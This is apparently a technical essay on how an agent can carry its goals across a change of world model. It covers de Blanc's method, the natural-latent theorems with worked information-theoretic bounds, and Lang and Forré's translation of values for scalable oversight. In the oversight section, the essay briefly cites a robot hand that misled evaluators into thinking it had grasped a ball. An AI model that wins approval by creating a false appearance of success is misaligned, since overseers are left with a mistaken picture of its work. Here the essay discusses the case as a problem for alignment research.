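In the second row, the agent needs no history. If the old model's last belief was that a was on the right, and the new model starts from the same moment, the agent can set the pointer to the stone now on the right. The third row assumes that odd and even numbers of swaps are equally likely. The agent gets stuck when it has neither a log nor a belief about the present that it can still connect to its sensors. Learning the new model from scratch isn't the obstacle in any row, since the agent can run a model learned this way over an old log as easily as any other.

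The robot might still find Ann by asking for her. Her friends and family use her name, and a change of software doesn't break the link between that name and her. The robot can call "Ann", see who answers, and learn the name from the people around it, as a new neighbour would. It could also ask the owner to point her out, but that is labelling by hand, which a principled rule was supposed to avoid. Either way, the robot depends on other people to be honest, and Bea could also answer to "Ann".

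## Do the theorems on translatable variables cover particular individuals?

De Blanc's method searches for the best map between two given models, without guaranteeing anything about the result. Wentworth and Lorell ask what conditions a variable must meet to have a guaranteed translation in any model that makes the same predictions, including models that don't exist yet. Such a guarantee would help the household robot with new software, provided the variable could stand for Ann. It would also help with goals more generally, because, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues, people's goals depend on hidden variables in their world models rather than on the low-level state of the universe.

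### Two conditions on a hidden variable

The theorem concerns two agents, or one agent before and after it changes its model. Both assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with its own hidden variable, Λ₀ in the old model and Λ₁ in the new one.

A variable mediates between two observations if they are independent once its value is known. The bias of a die, for example, mediates between rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. A variable is redundant if either observation alone determines it. The paper's example is the colour of a bike, which anyone can work out from any small patch of a photo of the bike. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is roughly a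 natural latent, since any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and the details of distant chunks are unrelated once it is known.

Suppose that Λ₀ mediates between X₁ and X₂. The theorem is that Λ₀ is a function of every mediating variable Λ₁ the new model could use if and only if Λ₀ is also redundant.

The "if" part holds because Λ₁ must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Either observation determines Λ₀, so this shared information includes the value of Λ₀, and Λ₁ must determine it too. For the "only if" part, the new model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, because each trivially mediates between the two. A variable that is a function of every possible Λ₁ is therefore a function of each observation alone, which is the definition of redundancy. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's forum post announcing the paper noted that the theorem needs the assumption that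 Λ₀ mediates. Otherwise Λ₀ could be a constant, which is a function of any variable but carries no information.

Real variables meet these conditions only approximately. Write H(Λ₀ | X₁) for the average uncertainty about Λ₀, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁, and I(X₁; X₂ | Λ₁) for the information that the observations still share once Λ₁ is known. Two standard inequalities then give a bound:

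H(Λ₀ | Λ₁) ≤ H(Λ₀ | X₁) + I(Λ₀; X₁ | Λ₁)

I(Λ₀; X₁ | Λ₁) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ₁) + H(Λ₀ | X₂)

Together they show that the uncertainty about Λ₀ given Λ₁ is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell write this bound as ε_med + 2ε_red and prove it with diagrams. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short algebraic proof and acknowledges that it may seem suspect to put both agents' hidden variables into one joint probability distribution. This matters little here because each term in the final bound involves only one agent's variable, so the bound holds for any joint distribution that agrees with both agents' own models.

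### A diamond with a distinctive flaw

Suppose the diamond in the vault has one of two flaw patterns, each equally likely. X₁ is an early inspection and X₂ a later one. Each misreads the pattern 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. (This calculation and the others below about stones and people are new, and nobody else has checked them.)

The true pattern mediates exactly, because the errors are independent. Redundancy fails slightly, by

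0.01 · log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 · log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.081 bits.

The bound is therefore 0 + 2 × 0.081, or about 0.16 bits, which is roughly the uncertainty of an agent that is 97.6% sure of the pattern. An agent that knows nothing about the pattern has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the new model uses the first reading as its hidden variable, the actual uncertainty is 0.08 bits. In a contrived case, where the new model has its own pattern variable that differs from the old one whenever the two inspections disagree, it is 0.14 bits, so the bound is not very loose.

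The paper's numerical example has the same form. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, finds the median result, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, so the coin's bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits. The paper leaves it as an exercise to show that this bound can be lowered to 0.058 bits, since the first batch determines its own median exactly and only one redundancy error counts.

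The same trick helps less with the diamond. Defining the old model's variable as "what the first inspection found" lowers the bound from 0.16 to 0.14 bits, but the variable then describes a reading rather than the diamond. Inspecting more carefully works better. Taking three independent looks at each inspection lowers the redundancy error to 0.0024 bits and the bound to about 0.005 bits.

None of these figures would change if a robber replaced the diamond with a perfect duplicate between the inspections, because the readings would have the same probabilities. The theorem carries over only a lasting profile, which the duplicate shares with the original.

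For people, a profile may be enough, such as the thirty yes-or-no facts that single someone out in a large city. If each inspection of a fact has a 1% error rate, the bound for the whole profile is 4.8 bits when each fact is inspected once and about 0.15 bits when each is inspected three times. An agent could carry over Ann's profile and then look for the woman who has it.

But "an inspection of Ann" already assumes that someone has found Ann. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are Monday's and Friday's footage of a room where Ann and Bea stand in random places. Each recording shows which two faces are present, so that variable is redundant. The face of the woman who stood on the left on Monday is not redundant, because Friday's footage leaves a full bit of uncertainty about it. The theorem can carry the pair of faces over to the new model, but the old model must already have attached the name "Ann" to one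 of them.

### Which of two duplicates

Now let J be which of two perfect duplicates is on the pedestal, with even odds. The readings don't depend on J, so an inspection leaves the full bit of uncertainty about J, which is the largest failure of redundancy possible for a one-bit variable.

No cleverer variable avoids this. If Λ is any variable that X₁ determines to within ε bits, then

I(J; Λ) ≤ I(J; X₁) + H(Λ | X₁) ≤ 0 + ε.

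A variable as recoverable as the flaw pattern thus contains at most 0.08 bits about which duplicate is which, and an exactly recoverable one contains none. This is a graded version of the result that swapping look-alikes leaves de Blanc's score unchanged. The new model may well have a variable for J, but this isn't guaranteed, because its hidden variable might be X₁, which contains no information about J.

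The situation changes if cameras record any swap. The theorem doesn't require the two observations to come from different times, so X₁ and X₂ could be recordings from two cameras that film the vault all day. Suppose there is an even chance that someone swaps the stones, and each camera independently gets this wrong 1% of the time. "The stones changed places" then has the same figures as the flaw pattern. If the new model's hidden variable accounts for everything the recordings share, it determines, to within 0.16 bits, whether the stones were swapped. The agent can then work out whether the stone on the pedestal is the one that was there at nine o'clock, even though the stones are exact duplicates.

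So the theorem can cover an individual that the agent identifies by its history, but only if both observations contain the relevant part of that history. In the diamond-vault problem, the robber defeats the cameras, so neither recording shows the swap. Another reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post raised the general difficulty that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

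### Why lasting objects are good candidates

One of the paper's informal examples is a Markov chain that runs for many steps. Its state divides into a part that almost certainly stays the same and a part whose final value is almost independent of its initial value. The conserved part should then be an approximate natural latent between the first and last states, because it can be determined almost exactly from either one, and the two are nearly independent given its value.

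A diamond's flaws are like the conserved part, and the direction it faces is like the rest. Suppose that each day a cleaner turns the diamond to its other side with probability 0.1, and a burglar replaces it with probability 0.0001. The replacement is equally likely to have either flaw pattern. The inspections are perfect, and the variable is the flaw pattern at the first inspection.

| Time between inspections | Mediation error | Redundancy error at the second inspection |
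|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.53 bits | 0.0008 bits |
| 30 days | 0.000001 bits | 0.016 bits |
| 30 years | Almost 0 | 0.92 bits |

After one day, the inspections have more in common than the pattern, because the diamond is probably still facing the same way. After thirty years, a burglar has probably replaced the diamond. The pattern is close to a natural latent for a period in between, which is long because flaws outlast almost everything else about the scene. Ordinary objects and people have many properties like this pattern.

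If the burglar always used perfect duplicates, the redundancy error would still be zero after thirty years, even though there would be a 67% chance by then that the original was gone.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible referents before hearing the word. This presumably applies to names as well as to words like "dog". A baby who learns what to call her grandmother has probably already noticed that the same woman keeps coming back. But the baby could notice this from her grandmother's face and voice alone, since few babies meet a perfect duplicate of someone they know.

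### What if the new model predicts better?

An agent usually replaces its model because the new one predicts better. The theorem can still apply, because it requires the two models to make the same predictions only about X₁ and X₂. For example, a model that includes viruses may predict blood tests differently from the old model and still make the same predictions about faces.

Two agents with the same sensors can still disagree. Friedl and colleagues observe that an AI may guess the shape and distance of objects much better than a human, even if both have the same observations and neither observes these properties directly. In replies to readers, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their results are not always robust when the agents agree only approximately about the observations, although the bound does tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy. They mention that a version based on Solomonoff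 induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program as an explanation of the data, avoids this problem.

They also withdrew a claim that would have extended the theorem. An older form of redundancy requires only that, once an agent knows either observation, the other adds nothing about the variable, so neither observation has to determine its value. They announced a proof that whenever a natural latent of this looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too, even under approximation. The proof had a fatal flaw, and their update describes the problem as open. The theorem about the stricter kind doesn't depend on the flawed proof.

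### Translating features and values

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study translation for a different purpose, to learn what a person values from her feedback on an AI's behaviour. In an early experiment they cite, evaluators watching a video of a robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the trainer knows that an evaluator believed this, he can treat her praise as praise for grasping.

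They assume that she thinks in terms of features, which are high-level properties of a trajectory, a whole sequence of states and actions. Let λ(ξ) list how strongly each feature is present in trajectory ξ, and let β(o) list how strongly she believes each feature is present after observation o. If R lists how much she values each feature, the trajectory's true value is λ(ξ)·R, and her feedback is β(o)·R.

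The AI has its own features, with corresponding lists λ̂ and β̂. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the AI's features into hers, so that Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every trajectory. It is compatible with her beliefs if Ψβ̂(o) = β(o) for every observation as well. Her values then move in the opposite direction, because

λ(ξ)·R = Ψλ̂(ξ)·R = λ̂(ξ)·ΨᵀR.

The AI can score trajectories in its own features by using ΨᵀR in place of R. De Blanc's agent similarly pulls its utility function back through φ.

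A morphism is a linear map, Φ, that takes the values her model allows to values the AI's model allows, and preserves the worth of every trajectory and the feedback on every observation. By Lang and Forré's equivalence theorem, a morphism exists exactly when the AI's model "covers" hers, meaning it can represent every combination of worth and feedback that hers can. A belief-compatible translation gives a morphism with Φ = Ψᵀ, and the converse holds if her model puts no limits on what she might value. The printed theorem seems to omit the condition that the AI's model must allow the translated values. If the AI's model allowed only the value zero for every feature, a perfect Ψ could exist without a morphism.

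Features can encode individuals. With the features "Ann is safe" and "Bea is safe", the goal of protecting Ann is R = (1, 0). Since features describe whole trajectories, "the original diamond is still in the vault" can also be a feature. But the translation has to be linear. In the earlier two-bit model, Bea is safe when exactly one of u and v is 1, which is u + v − 2uv. No linear function of u and v equals this, so Ψ can't translate "Bea is safe" unless the AI also has a feature for the product uv. A map between whole states can translate it without that feature.

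We may also be unable to learn from feedback whom the evaluator cares about. If she can't tell Ann from Bea in any observation, β always gives their two features equal strength. Adding (1, −1) to R then leaves her feedback unchanged but changes the value of any trajectory where only one woman is safe.

Lang and Forré give a similar example on a two-by-two grid with a robot hand and a button. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one. A reward of 1 for a press in one state and −1 for a press in its mirror image has no effect on her feedback. They remove the ambiguity by assuming that she values states equally if they differ only by a rotation or reflection. This is sensible for a button, but the matching assumption for people, that her goal doesn't depend on who is who, would rule out protecting Ann in particular.

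### Guarantees and optimisation

The three approaches need different things from the two models.

| | De Blanc | Wentworth and Lorell | Lang and Forré |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both sides must share | Sensors and actions | Predictions about two observations | Trajectories and observations |
| What the method translates | Whole states | Hidden variables | Features and values |
| Guarantee | None | The old variable is a function of the new one | Correct values, if the AI's model covers the human's and feedback leaves no ambiguity |
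| Treatment of small errors | Minimises a total divergence | Bounds the uncertainty in bits | Left to future work |

De Blanc expected two models of the same reality to resemble that reality and therefore each other. His search depends on that resemblance. The theorem on natural latents allows the models to be completely different inside, but it proves that a translation exists and does not involve finding the relevant variable in a real model. Lang and Forré likewise only need Ψ to exist. They suggest using a large AI model's internal activity as λ̂, hoping it is rich enough for such a Ψ to exist, and call the proposal preliminary.

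An agent can check for redundancy before it has a new model, because the check uses only its current variables and its predictions about X₁ and X₂. It could learn that Ann's profile will carry over and that "the first of the two duplicates" may not. It could then start recording where each duplicate goes while it can still tell them apart.
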